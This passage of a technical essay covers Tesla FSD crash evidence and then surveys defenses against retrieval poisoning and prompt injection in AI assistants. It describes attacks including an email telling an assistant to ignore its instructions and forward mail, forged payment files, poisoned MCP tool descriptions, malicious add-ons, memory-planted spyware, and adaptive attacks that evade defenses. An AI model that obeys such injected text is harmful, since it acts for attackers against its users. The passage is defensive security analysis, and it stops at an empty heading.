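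The fallback also assumes that the driver is paying attention. In the Tempe crash, that assumption failed even with a paid operator whose only job was to supervise the car. For ordinary drivers, part of the dispute is about what Tesla tells them. In its letter, NHTSA lists 15 public statements and asks whether each is accurate. In one, Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, a user asked whether it was possible to text while using FSD, and Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, answered, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". On its website, Tesla says that FSD "Drives for You" and states in a smaller footnote that active supervision is required.

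Topka (2025), the director of NHTSA's defects office, raised a related worry in a message to Tesla about a feature that appeared to suggest FSD to drivers who might be drowsy. Drowsy drivers are the least able to supervise it. If Tesla's safety case depends on an attentive driver, anything that encourages inattention makes that assumption less likely to hold.

Drivers are supposed to compensate for the weaknesses of the cameras, and software alerts are supposed to keep drivers attentive. Regulators have questioned these alerts as well as the driving software. In 2023, Tesla recalled more than 2 million cars because Autopilot, its simpler driver-assistance system, did not do enough to alert inattentive drivers. NHTSA then opened an inquiry into whether the remedy worked (*Information Request ID RQ24009*, 2024).

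A taxi without a supervising driver can't alert someone to take over, so it has to slow down or stop by itself. Before Tesla launched its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, NHTSA asked how the cars would respond to reduced visibility, as Sowetan's *US agency asks Tesla to answer questions on Texas robotaxi plan* (2025) reported. The Cruise crash shows that a car may need accurate perception even to slow down or stop safely.

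### What nine crashes can show

The nine crashes are good evidence that the monitor can fail on public roads, in conditions that drivers meet fairly often. Musk has written that FSD "can operate in all conditions". If he meant safely, NHTSA's findings contradict the claim, because one well-documented failure is enough to refute it.

The nine crashes aren't enough to calculate how often the monitor fails. That also requires knowing how far people drove with FSD on in glare, fog and dust. Nine crashes would be one per 11 million miles if they drove 100 million miles in such conditions, but one per 110,000 miles if they drove 1 million. The figure of 3.2 million cars doesn't provide that distance, because it counts cars equipped with FSD, and NHTSA has had to ask Tesla which of them have an active subscription.

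The July letter asks for monthly mileage in each driving mode since July 2024. Those figures will help, but they don't separate clear days from foggy ones, and they start after the Arizona crash. Even with perfect mileage figures, nine crashes are too few to estimate the rate precisely. If such crashes occur independently at a steady rate, the expected number over the same distance could be anywhere from about 4 to 17.

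The count may also be too low. NHTSA believes that Tesla's data limitations could have led to under-reporting for part of the period. A separate NHTSA inquiry, *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), concerns numerous Tesla crash reports that arrived several months or more after the crashes. On the other hand, a crash in fog may have had another cause. The July letter covers any crash with reduced visibility in which FSD was on at some point in the last 15 seconds, even if the only evidence of poor visibility is a customer's allegation.

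The crashes also don't show how often the monitor succeeds. If it recognizes glare and the driver takes over safely, there is no crash to report. The crash files would look the same whether the monitor missed nine out of 20 dangerous situations or nine out of 20,000.

These crashes also don't show whether FSD is worse than a human driver in the same conditions. In Arizona, glare had already caused other cars to crash before the Tesla arrived. A fair comparison would need crash rates for people driving similar cars on similar roads in similar glare. Tesla has repeatedly said that FSD is far safer than human driving, but Senator Markey's office (2026), citing a Reuters investigation, called the analysis behind this claim weak and misleading.

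How often incidents happen can affect what a regulator does. NHTSA closed a different investigation, into a feature that lets owners move their Teslas remotely, because incidents were rare and minor. NTD's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla’s Remote-Driving Feature, Citing Low Risk* reports that Tesla had by then released six updates to improve how the cars detect blocked cameras. The FSD crashes include a death, so the agency can't call them minor, but it still has to judge how common they are.

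In November 2026, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) described three more fatal crashes in which one of Tesla's driver-assistance systems was reportedly on. New cases like these are hard for outsiders to assess because the federal records are redacted.

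## Answers drawn from web pages, some of them malicious

Fog degrades a camera's images by accident, but a language model searching the web may find a page that somebody wrote to make it give a wrong answer.

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) lets a model use information that it didn't learn in training. A retriever, such as a search engine, picks the k passages most relevant to the user's question, where k is often ten. Software adds them to the prompt, and the model answers from them. Google's AI Overviews and ChatGPT's search work this way. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the model Llama 2 answered 2% of a set of news questions correctly without retrieved passages and 61% with them.

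In a retrieval corruption attack, an attacker plants passages that the retriever will pick. A planted passage may contain a falsehood, such as that Mount Fuji is the world's highest mountain, or an instruction to the model, which the next section covers. With one false passage among ten, Mistral-7B, a small open model, gave the attacker's answer to 80% of the news questions. Bad passages don't always come from attackers. Google's AI Overviews once suggested putting glue on pizza because of unreliable content on a web page.

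Designers assume a limit on the number of bad passages, as an aircraft designer might assume that at most one of three altimeters is wrong. A limit on how wrong each passage can be is no use, because a writer can make a false statement as far from the truth as they like.

### Counting attacked sensors

Control engineers had already worked out how much this kind of assumption can support. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, consider a machine that follows a known linear model:

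> x(t+1) = A x(t)
> y(t) = C x(t) + e(t)

Here x is the state, y is the list of sensor readings, and e is whatever the attacker adds. The attacker controls up to q sensors, always the same ones, and can make them report anything. For all other sensors, e is zero.

A state is observable if the sensor readings over time determine it. Fawzi and colleagues proved that software can always recover the state despite attacks on q sensors if and only if the state stays observable after any 2q sensors are removed.

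To see where the factor of two comes from, suppose only 2q sensors would read differently in state a and state b. If the true state is a, the attacker makes half of these sensors report what they would report in b. If the true state is b, the attacker makes the other half report what they would report in a. The readings are identical in both cases, so no software can tell which state is the true one.

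A robot moving along a corridor at constant speed might have three position sensors and two speed sensors. If any two are removed, at least one position sensor remains, and its successive readings also reveal the speed. The robot can therefore tolerate an attack on one sensor. It can't tolerate attacks on two, even though the other three would still be correct, because two position sensors that agree on a false position can outnumber the third.

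No system can always tolerate attacks on half or more of its sensors. Almost all choices of A and C let a system tolerate attacks on any number below half, but a real machine like the robot can be an exception. Collecting more data doesn't raise the limit once each sensor has supplied as many readings as there are state variables. *Sparsity in control problems* (2026), a survey, still gives the same limit.

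A retrieved passage can be irrelevant, just as a speed sensor can. A page about Everest's climate counts as one of the ten passages but doesn't help establish which mountain is highest.

### RobustRAG

Xiang and colleagues designed RobustRAG so that a bad passage can't affect how the model reads the others. The software divides the passages into groups, by default one passage per group. The model uses each group on its own to answer the question, or replies that it doesn't know, and the software combines the answers.

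For multiple-choice questions, the software takes a vote among the retrieved passages. An attacker who plants k′ passages pushes k′ honest ones out of the top k and adds at most k′ votes to a wrong answer. If the right answer leads by more than k′ votes among the remaining honest passages, it wins whatever the planted ones contain. For example, if nine honest passages give six votes for Everest and two for K2, one planted passage can't change the result. If the honest votes split four to three, the planted passage can force a tie.

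Free-form answers are harder to count, since "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are the same answer in different words. One version of RobustRAG extracts keywords from each answer, counts each keyword once per answer, and discards the rare ones. The model then writes its final answer from the remaining list of keywords, without seeing any passages. With ten answers and the paper's settings, a keyword has to appear in at least two answers, so one planted passage alone can't add "Fuji" to the list.

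If exactly one honest answer contains a keyword, the attacker can still decide whether that keyword survives. To certify a question, the software runs the model on every combination of these borderline keywords. If the final answer is right every time, the software certifies that no set of k′ planted passages can make the system answer the question wrongly.

On 100 news questions from RealtimeQA, Mistral-7B with the keyword method answered 71% correctly without an attack, compared with 69% for ordinary RAG. The researchers could certify 38% accuracy with one corrupted passage in ten, but 0% with five in ten. Ordinary RAG had no certified answers. These 2024 figures are for a small model, and they matter mainly because they were the first of their kind for free-form text.

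When the researchers planted false passages, the system still answered 72% of the questions correctly, compared with the certified 38%. The certificate also covers attacks that nobody has tried. Some of the uncertified questions may be vulnerable to a better attack, while others may be safe but impossible to certify with this method.

Nobody can compute the certificate for a live question, because the procedure requires the right answer and a set of passages known to be clean. The 38% therefore describes the test set, and applying it to new questions requires a second assumption, that they resemble the test questions.

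### Three newer methods

Because keywords lose a lot of information, *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) uses the separate answers only to choose passages. A second model checks each pair of answers for contradictions, and the software keeps the largest set of passages whose answers don't contradict each other. If two sets are equally large, it prefers the one with higher-ranked search results, which should be harder to corrupt. The main model then reads the chosen passages in full. In a biography-writing test without an attack, Llama 3.2 scored 73 out of 100 with this method and 56 with RobustRAG.

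The researchers prove that if at most a fifth of the passages are corrupted and the contradiction detector rarely errs, the chance of a malicious passage surviving shrinks exponentially as the number of passages grows. With a perfect detector, the guarantee would hold as long as fewer than half the passages were corrupted.

The detector must meet a strict condition. With m honest passages, it must report a false contradiction between two of them less than 1/(2m) of the time, which is 6.25% for eight honest passages and about 3.1% for 16. The chosen detector mislabels about 9% of pairs in a standard test. Not all of these mistakes are false contradictions, so it may still meet the condition for ten passages. But the condition gets harder to meet as the number of passages grows, and the theorem is strong only when that number is large.

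Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PRA-RAG*, work with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. Their software forms every subset of n passages and represents each subset as a point. It then finds the smallest ball, centered on one of the points, that contains more than half of them. The model receives a weighted average of the passages in the central subset. The method needs a majority of subsets to be free of planted passages:

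> C(k − k′, n) > ½ · C(k, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For ten passages, the number of clean subsets falls quickly:

| Corrupted passages | Clean single passages (of 10) | Clean pairs (of 45) | Clean subsets of three (of 120) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 36 | 84 |
| 2 | 8 | 28 | 56 |
| 3 | 7 | 21 | 35 |
| 4 | 6 | 15 | 20 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 10 |

With subsets of three drawn from ten passages, one malicious passage leaves 84 of the 120 subsets clean, and the certificate holds. Two malicious passages leave only 56 clean, which is less than half, so the certificate fails even though 80% of the passages are benign.

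The main experiments used eight passages in subsets of three, with 20% of the passages poisoned. Since 20% of eight is 1.6, the number of clean subsets depends on how the researchers rounded. One poisoned passage leaves enough clean subsets (35 of 56), but two leave too few (20). Either way, the method did well in practice. With Mistral-7B on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the main attack succeeded 1% of the time.

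The certificate limits how far planted passages can shift the embedding, but it doesn't guarantee a correct answer. In the same test, the average certified limit was 1.23 radians, or about 70 degrees. Embeddings 90 degrees apart have no similarity by this measure, so the certificate permits a large change in meaning. The researchers write that they don't assume a strict geometric separation between clean and poisoned passages, but they later rely on a separability assumption to show that the center of the ball belongs to the clean passages.

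*RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a second model to look for planted passages. It gives this model the question with and without each passage and records how the passage shifts the model's internal state. Genuine passages should shift it in similar directions. The software then finds the geometric median of the shifts, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. It drops passages whose shifts are far from this point, which a minority of outliers can't move very far.

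The researchers prove that no planted passage gets through if fewer than half are planted, the honest ones cluster tightly enough, and the planted ones lie far enough away. They also assume that the attacker can't access the second model. One condition is that the average shift from honest passages must be more than k/(k − 2k′) times the greatest distance between any two of them, where k is the number of passages and k′ is the number planted. For ten passages, this factor is 1.25 with one planted passage and 5 with four, so six honest passages have to cluster much more tightly than nine.

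Their measurements fit this. When up to two in ten passages were planted, fewer than 14% of attacks succeeded. Once about four in ten were planted, the attacker's answer came up more often than the correct one, even though most of the passages were still genuine.

| Method | Limit on corrupted passages | Other main assumptions | What the proof provides |
|---|---|---|---|
| RobustRAG | A number chosen in advance, less than the right answer's lead in a vote | New questions resemble the test questions | Correct answers to the certified questions |
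| ReliabilityRAG | One fifth, or under half with a perfect detector | The detector rarely errs | Probably no malicious passage reaches the model |
| PRA-RAG | More than half of the subsets must be clean | Clean and planted passages are separable | A limit on the change in the embedding |
| RAGSentinel | Under half | Honest passages cluster away from planted ones, and the second model is out of reach | No malicious passage reaches the model |

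### Is planting a majority too expensive?

Tan, Zheng and colleagues defend their limit by arguing that heavy poisoning "incurs prohibitive costs", but they give no figures. Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues (2026), in *Through the Stealth Lens*, also call attacks on a majority of passages impractical because of the cost. Shen and colleagues argue, more convincingly, that search engines have spent more than two decades fighting people who try to manipulate their rankings.

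This argument is convincing for questions that many reputable sites answer. To fill six of the top ten results about the world's highest mountain, an attacker would have to outrank encyclopedias and major news sites. The argument is weaker for topics that few sites cover, because the attacker needs a majority only among the passages retrieved for one question. For PRA-RAG with ten passages in subsets of three, the attacker doesn't even need a majority, since two planted pages are enough to void the certificate.

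Researchers call a topic with little or no mainstream coverage a data void. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on such topics. Each model repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-directed or Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of its 128 counted answers. Because the topics were chosen for their data voids, this isn't the rate for ordinary questions. The result shows that the honest-majority assumption is weakest where few honest sites cover a topic.

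The language of the question also affects how often hostile sources appear in answers. Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026), in *LLM grooming, measured*, collected 18,263 answers about Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election from four AI assistants. Sources that hostile states own or influence appeared in 34.6% of the Russian answers, 9.8% of the English ones and 4.0% of the Latvian ones. The share did not rise before the election, so the researchers attribute the differences mainly to how the assistants retrieve pages. An answer can cite one hostile source and nine good ones, so these figures don't show that most passages were bad. But if a designer sets k′ = 1 after testing in Latvian, that value could easily be wrong for questions in Russian.

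Some publishers seem to target language models directly. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports that the monitoring group NewsGuard warned in early 2025 that Russia's Pravda network was flooding the web with Kremlin narratives so that models would pick them up. The article also covers a study by the think tank Demos of 3,000 answers from five models. About one in six answers supported or reinforced claims by a Russian propaganda organization under EU sanctions, while 52% directly refuted them. Demos also describes a tactic of placing false material on sites that look credible.

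Copying makes it even easier for an attacker to get a majority. An attacker usually has to break into each sensor separately, but one publisher can put the same story on six sites with almost no effort. If the retriever picks all six, a method that counts passages will count six votes from one source. Honest newspapers can cause the same problem when many of them reprint a news agency's mistake. Software can remove exact duplicates, but an attacker can have a language model reword each copy.

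The figures from GDI, Demos and the Latvian study count answers or citations. Testing the honest-majority assumption directly would mean taking a broad sample of real questions and counting the malicious and useful passages among the top ten results for each. The available evidence suggests that the assumption is reasonable for well-covered topics but unsafe as a general rule.

### Why the text alone can't settle it

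Suppose a user asks when a company was founded. Four of the retrieved passages give 1998 and six give 2003. Perhaps someone planted the six and 1998 is right, or someone planted the four and 2003 is right. The passages are word for word the same in both cases, so any method that uses only their text will give the same answer in both and be wrong in one of them.

The argument about states a and b also applies here. A majority vote picks 2003 because the honest-majority assumption rules out the first case. If the assumption is false, the user gets the attacker's answer, supported by six sources. Choudhary and colleagues call guaranteed robustness against a corrupted majority "information-theoretically impossible without external ground truth".

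Xiang and colleagues point out that the number of malicious passages should be compared with the number of useful ones. If only one of eight honest passages mentions the founding date, two planted passages are enough to outnumber it. A data void is an extreme case, in which a single planted passage may be the only one that answers the question.

The impossibility concerns the worst case, and real attackers may be careless. Six planted passages that give six different years would lose a vote to four honest ones that agree. In control theory, *State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks* (2025) likewise shows that software can recover a system's state when half or more of the sensors are corrupted, provided extra conditions hold.

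A few planted passages may also be detectable, because they have to override many legitimate ones. Choudhary and colleagues measure how much of the model's attention, its internal weighting of the input, each passage receives while the model writes its answer. They remove passages that receive an unusually large share. This raised accuracy by up to about 20% over other defenses, but attacks designed to evade the filter succeeded up to 35% of the time. The filter also depends on the planted passages being few, since a majority can determine the answer without standing out.

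### Information from outside the passages

One kind of outside information is prior knowledge. Fawzi and colleagues note that engineers can exclude states they know to be impossible, such as negative values of a quantity that is never negative. Similarly, a language model can use what it learned in training to reject the claim about Mount Fuji. Prior knowledge helps less with last week's news, which is a main reason for using retrieval.

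Search rank is another signal, but it works only if there are reputable pages to rank above the planted ones. ReliabilityRAG performed well when Shen and colleagues corrupted up to 40% of 50 passages, but they had removed irrelevant ones and attacked only the lowest-ranked passages.

Software could also exclude publishers with a known record of deception. GDI suggests a regularly updated list of sites attributed to malicious states. Some lists already exist, but AI companies don't always apply them. According to The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026), Reporters Without Borders found that most chatbots still give users access to content from Russian state media under EU sanctions. Blocking these outlets would be an easy improvement, but it wouldn't catch new sites or false stories on sites that look credible.

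A single source known to be reliable can settle a question, however many passages disagree with it. For the founding date, that source could be an official company register. Relying on the register replaces the assumption of an honest majority with the assumption that the record really came from the register.

If no such source exists, the system can still track the possibilities. *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2024) studies machines with too many attacked sensors to identify the true state. If the state stays observable after any s sensors are removed, instead of any 2s, an attack on s sensors leaves only a finite list of possible states. The corridor robot is in this position when an attacker controls two of its sensors. The controller can then look for a command that is safe in every state on the list, as one of the filters for the simulated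 drone did.

An assistant can similarly give both founding dates and the sources for each. An agent that has to act can look for a step that is acceptable whichever answer is right. If it finds two different account numbers for a supplier, for instance, it can hold the payment until someone has called the supplier to check.

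## Assistants that label their inputs as trusted or untrusted

A document can give an assistant false information, such as a wrong account number. It can also contain instructions addressed to the assistant, such as a request to forward the user's mail. An assistant that follows those instructions is acting on behalf of whoever wrote the document.

### How one email can redirect an assistant

A language model only produces text, so the software around it carries out its actions. The software sends the model the conversation so far, along with a description of each available tool. The model replies with an answer for the user or a request to call a tool, for example to read the latest emails. If it requests a tool, the software runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything to the model again. This tool-calling loop continues until the model answers the user.

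*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who asks an assistant to summarize recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. An attacker has sent the user an email telling the assistant to ignore its earlier instructions and send the user's top email to an outside address. The model receives the user's request and the attacker's text in one prompt, and nothing guarantees that it will treat them differently. The prompt injection succeeds if the model follows the attacker's instructions.

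Developers can train models to resist such text or try to filter it out. Both make successful attacks rarer, but an attacker can keep rewording a message until it works. Dongol (2026) notes in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* that Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to bypass twelve recent defenses against prompt injection and similar attacks.

### Labels instead of filters

Information-flow control relies on where a text came from, regardless of its wording. Each piece of data carries a provenance label that records whether the source is trusted and who may read the data.

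When an assistant combines data, the result's label combines the restrictions on all the sources. Anything based partly on untrusted data counts as untrusted. If Ana, Ben and Cleo may read one document, and Ben, Cleo and Dev may read another, only Ben and Cleo may read a text based on both. A model's reply normally gets the combined label of its whole prompt, because it is hard to tell which parts of the prompt influenced the reply.

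Ordinary software checks the labels against a policy before the assistant takes a consequential action, such as sending money or email. A typical policy has two rules: the decision to act must come from a trusted conversation, and every recipient of the data must be allowed to read it. The table applies the first rule to the email example.

| Step | Label of the conversation | Check |
|---|---|---|
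| User asks for the summary | Trusted | None needed |
| Model requests the emails | Trusted | None needed, since reading is harmless |
| Emails enter the conversation | Untrusted | None needed |
| Model tries to email the attacker | Untrusted | Software blocks the call |
| Model tries to email the manager | Untrusted | Software blocks the call |

The attack fails however the attacker words it, because the check never looks at the wording. Unfortunately, the user's task fails too.

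### Noninterference

The strongest guarantee that labels can support is noninterference, which means that changing the untrusted inputs can't change protected actions:

> If two runs start from the same trusted inputs, the parts of their outputs labeled trusted are also the same, even if their untrusted inputs differ.

In the example, replacing the attacker's email with a harmless one must not change whom the assistant writes to. Models generate text partly at random, so "not change" means that each possible outcome is as probable as before. The definition also applies to secrets: changing the secret inputs must not change anything the public can see.

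The methods in the previous section needed a limit on how many retrieved passages were malicious, but noninterference holds even if every untrusted input is malicious. In the notation of the first section, H(x) contains every possible text, provided that each text carries the right label, so the channel assumption concerns only the labels.

### FIDES

Costa and colleagues built FIDES at Microsoft to enforce such policies while blocking fewer ordinary tasks. When a tool returns data that would make the conversation untrusted, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the name to another tool, and FIDES fills in the content.

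To summarize hidden emails, the main model sends them to a quarantined model, a second language model that has no tools. The quarantined model's summary goes into another hidden variable. The main model then calls the software to send that variable to the manager. The call passes the check even though the message body is untrusted, because the decision to send it and the choice of recipient both came from a trusted conversation.

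The attacker's email can still affect that body. Costa and colleagues point out that it could make the quarantined model write an empty summary. The policy protects the manager from receiving an email the user never asked for, but not from a bad summary.

Some tasks require the main model to learn something about the content, such as whether an email asks for a meeting. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model's answer to yes or no, which gives an attacker control over one bit. A choice from four categories gives two bits. These answers are too short to carry an instruction, so a policy may allow the assistant to act on them. But if the question is whether to approve a refund, control over one bit could let an attacker get it approved.

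FIDES enforces explicit secrecy, a weaker formal guarantee than noninterference. The assistant doesn't copy secret data to places where the labels forbid it, but an observer may still learn something from which tools it calls. If the assistant emails a supplier only when the user's bank balance is high, the email reveals something about the balance without containing it. Costa and colleagues consider noninterference too restrictive here, because it would prevent the assistant from doing almost anything publicly visible after calling a tool that may read secrets.

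They tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 36 attack goals in four simulated settings. Their main tests used GPT-4o, now an old model. Without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary assistant and 21 against FIDES. With checks, none succeeded against either, after the researchers excluded cases that AgentDojo scored wrongly or that the policy was meant to allow. The table shows how many user tasks each assistant completed when not under attack.

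| Setting | Ordinary assistant, no checks | Ordinary assistant, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messaging | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Hidden variables recovered part of the loss in every category except travel. There, the policy already allowed many actions in an untrusted conversation, and GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. With the stronger model o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

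AgentDojo has no trust labels, so the researchers added them, marking a field untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. This guaranteed that the labels were correct. The result is good evidence that the checks work when the labels are right, but it doesn't show how often a company would label its own mailboxes and databases correctly.

FIDES also assumes that user messages and the agent's setup, "including LLMs, system messages and tool descriptions", are "trusted and public". In its threat model, an attacker may tamper with the data that tools fetch from untrusted sources, but not with user messages or the agent's setup.

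### A proof for every program

Software that tracks labels can have subtle gaps. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, found one in CaMeL, another defense that separates a planning model from a quarantined one. Suppose a program sets a variable to "rich" and changes it to "not rich" only if the user's secret bank balance is low. CaMeL marks the variable as secret only when the program makes that change. If the balance is high, the variable still holds "rich" with a public label, and the assistant can send it to anyone.

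To rule out such gaps, Garby and colleagues designed the LLMbda calculus, a small programming language for writing agents. Every value carries a label, and so does the conversation with the model. Programs can copy or clear a conversation, so a programmer can create a quarantined model with a few lines of code.

The main theorem is that every program in this language, including those that run code written by the model, satisfies a form of noninterference. The theorem makes no assumption about how well the model behaves. The researchers checked the proof in Lean, a proof-checking language, and also used Lean to write the software that calls the model, so the theorem applies to the program that actually runs.

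This form of noninterference has one exception: a protected input may affect whether a program finishes. For example, a run stops if it violates a policy, and an observer might notice the stop. The theorem limits how much such stops can reveal. If two runs that should look alike fail to finish 2% and 4% of the time, the probability of any visible outcome differs between them by at most 3 percentage points, the average of the two rates.

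The theorem still depends on a developer labeling each source correctly and putting a check on every sensitive tool. Its model of the world is also simple, since it treats all data sources as part of the program.

### The file that said whom to pay

Garby and colleagues used the language to build an assistant called Randori and tested it on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Randori first tries out its plan on invented data. It then writes a final plan before reading any real file, so injected text can't change it.

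The researchers tested nine attacks on each of 16 tasks, running every combination three times with each of three models. Attacks succeeded in two of the 1,296 runs. However, in 97 of the 144 combinations the attack required an action that would never appear in a plan for the user's task, so writing the plan in advance was enough to stop it. The other 47 combinations account for 423 runs, so the success rate in these harder cases was about 0.5%.

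Both successful attacks involved the same task and the same model, GPT-5.2. The user had told the assistant to read a file and follow the payment instructions in it. The attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request, and the assistant paid it.

In this case, a genuine bill and a forged one would have the same label, because both would come from a file that outsiders can write. A rule based on the label must therefore block both or allow both. Noninterference requires that the file have no influence on the payment, but the user asked for the file to determine the payment. The forged bill doesn't need to contain a suspicious instruction, since a false account number in an otherwise ordinary document is enough to misdirect the payment.

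To tell real bills from forged ones, the assistant needs more information, such as the sending company's digital signature. The user could also set limits in advance. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that when a user explicitly tells an agent to follow a document, the document's instructions count as authorized within the scope the user delegated. If that scope were "bills under $100 from companies I have paid before", most forgeries would fall outside it.

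Randori could pay only because its plan used endorsement, an explicit command that relabels untrusted data as trusted. Three of the 16 tasks require the assistant to act on the contents of a file, which is impossible without endorsement. When the researchers removed the command, completed runs fell from 36 to 30 out of 48 with the model Qwen3.7-plus, and from 31 to 26 with MiMo-v2.5. No attack succeeded against either model, with or without endorsement. The researchers didn't repeat this comparison with GPT-5.2, but without endorsement the check on the recipient would have blocked both forged payments.

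Strict checks without endorsement reduce the number of tasks an assistant completes. With GPT-5.2, CaMeL completed 32 of 48 unattacked runs with its policy checks off and 18 with them on.

Endorsement gives up protection only against untrusted data. Garby and colleagues proved that no use of it can weaken the guarantee for secrets. It also appears as a command in the plan, so a reviewer can look for it. But the theorem doesn't rule out a careless plan that endorses everything it reads.

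A person can also endorse data. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma et al., 2026) extended FIDES with an agent called Prudentia that can ask the user to do this. Suppose an email lists ten tasks, each of which requires a consequential action. If the user endorses the email, the assistant can do all ten after asking once. Otherwise it has to ask for approval ten times. On AgentDojo, Prudentia needed up to 1.9 times fewer human interventions than earlier designs.

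A user who endorses the whole email at once may skim it and miss an eleventh item that an attacker added. With separate approvals, the assistant would ask about that item alone. But people who have to approve everything may stop reading the questions, so ten approvals aren't necessarily safer than one careful endorsement.

### Comparing an agent with one that never obeys

Dongol argues that noninterference is too strong for useful agents. His example is an assistant that answers meeting requests by sending the user's calendar to whoever asks. An attacker who requests a meeting gets the calendar, so what the attacker sees depends on the user's private data. Noninterference forbids that dependence, even though the user wants the assistant to send the calendar.

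A developer can write a policy that lists what the assistant may disclose, but Dongol objects that each task needs its own policy. He instead compares the real agent with a reference agent, which follows the same plan under the same checks but never obeys untrusted content. The real agent is relatively secure if:

> If an attacker can distinguish two possible values of the user's secrets by attacking the real agent, the attacker can also distinguish them by sending some input to the reference agent.

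Suppose the attacker's email tells the assistant to send the calendar, and the assistant obeys. Dongol's criterion accepts this, because the attacker could have gotten the calendar by requesting a meeting. If the email also makes the assistant send a password reset code, the criterion rejects it, since no email would make the reference agent reveal the code.

Dongol proved that the software meets the criterion if, by the time the agent first reads untrusted content, it has permanently withdrawn every tool that injected text could call. If it waits until after the read, an injected call can run before the tools are withdrawn. The proof, which he checked with the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, holds for any plan. It assumes that each injection triggers a single call, that the times at which the model follows injected instructions don't depend on the secrets, and that the attacker can't see the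 timing of messages.

The drawback is that the assistant can't answer an email after reading it. Human approval can solve this, but the protection depends on how specific the approval is. If the user approves only "one email", an injected call may use that approval to send something else. If the user approves the exact recipient and text, an injected call can at most send the approved message early.

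The criterion has gaps, some of which Dongol points out. For example, an assistant might answer whether a guess at the user's four-digit PIN is correct. An attacker can tell any two PINs apart by guessing one of them, so an injection that reveals the whole PIN counts as relatively secure, even though the attacker would otherwise have needed up to 9,999 guesses. Dongol defines a stricter version that rejects this case by requiring the attacker to choose the reference agent's input without knowing the secrets.

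Relative security also covers only information leaks. It does not cover the forged bill, because the attacker gets money instead. An assistant that refuses every request also satisfies relative security, so developers have to test usefulness separately.

For disclosure, I would not treat this as a defeat for noninterference, since a program in the LLMbda calculus can also permit chosen exceptions.

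With explicit permissions, a developer or user decides on the exceptions, whereas in Dongol's comparison they come from the plan. If the plan discloses too much, the reference agent does too, so the criterion does not detect the problem.

### Altered tool descriptions

All these guarantees depend on the trusted channels staying trustworthy. Many agents find their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets outside servers offer tools along with descriptions. These descriptions go into the model's prompt to explain how to use each tool, so an attacker who runs or takes over a server can put instructions in them.

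According to *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026), agent frameworks pass these fields to the model without validating them. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (2026) reports that attacks using malicious tool descriptions from a public collection succeeded in 36.7% to 48.3% of tests across three models. With 60 tests per model, each rate is uncertain by about 12 percentage points either way, but successful attacks were clearly not rare.

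Labeling the tool descriptions as untrusted wouldn't be enough, because in FIDES a model's reply takes the combined label of the conversation and the tool descriptions. One untrusted description would make every reply untrusted, and the software would block any action that requires a trusted decision.

*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) offers a way around this. In one mode of the system, the model plans without seeing the installed tools. Using only the user's request, it describes the tools it needs, and a later step matches these descriptions to real tools. The task fails if no tool matches, which happened often enough to be the method's main limitation.

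A tool's code can also be malicious even when its description looks honest, a distinction *MCP-DPT* (2026) makes in its classification of attacks. Qu and colleagues describe a real campaign, ClawHavoc, that planted malicious add-ons on ClawHub, a site where users of the OpenClaw agent share them. The add-ons posed as wallet, trading and productivity tools and could steal passwords and cryptocurrency. Qu and colleagues give their number as over 1,000 in one part of the paper and as hundreds in another. Labels on the agent's data offer little protection because the theft happens inside the tool, after the software has approved the call.

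### Stored memory

An assistant with a memory can act on something it read on an earlier day. Girrens and Wang give the example of a user who asks an assistant on Monday to find an invoice and remember its details. The invoice contains an attacker's account number. On Tuesday, the user asks the assistant to pay "the invoice we discussed yesterday". If the memory stored the account number without its label, the number may look like something the user provided.

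Rehberger described a related attack on ChatGPT in a September 2024 blog post, which Dongol cites. The attack planted spyware instructions in the assistant's long-term memory so that they could keep working in later conversations. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, accordingly treats inserting malicious content and activating it later as separate stages. A check limited to the current conversation can miss the connection between the two.

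SPA stores each item with its original label and shows the planning model only a description of the item. The software retrieves the content during execution and restores its label. No attacks succeeded in tests with single requests, and 0.2% succeeded in tests with several connected requests. But the label checks reduced the share of completed tasks from 53.0% to 29.0% with single requests and from 62.5% to 35.3% with connected ones. The method also depends on the descriptions containing no text from an attacker, since the planning model reads them.

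### Summaries of long conversations

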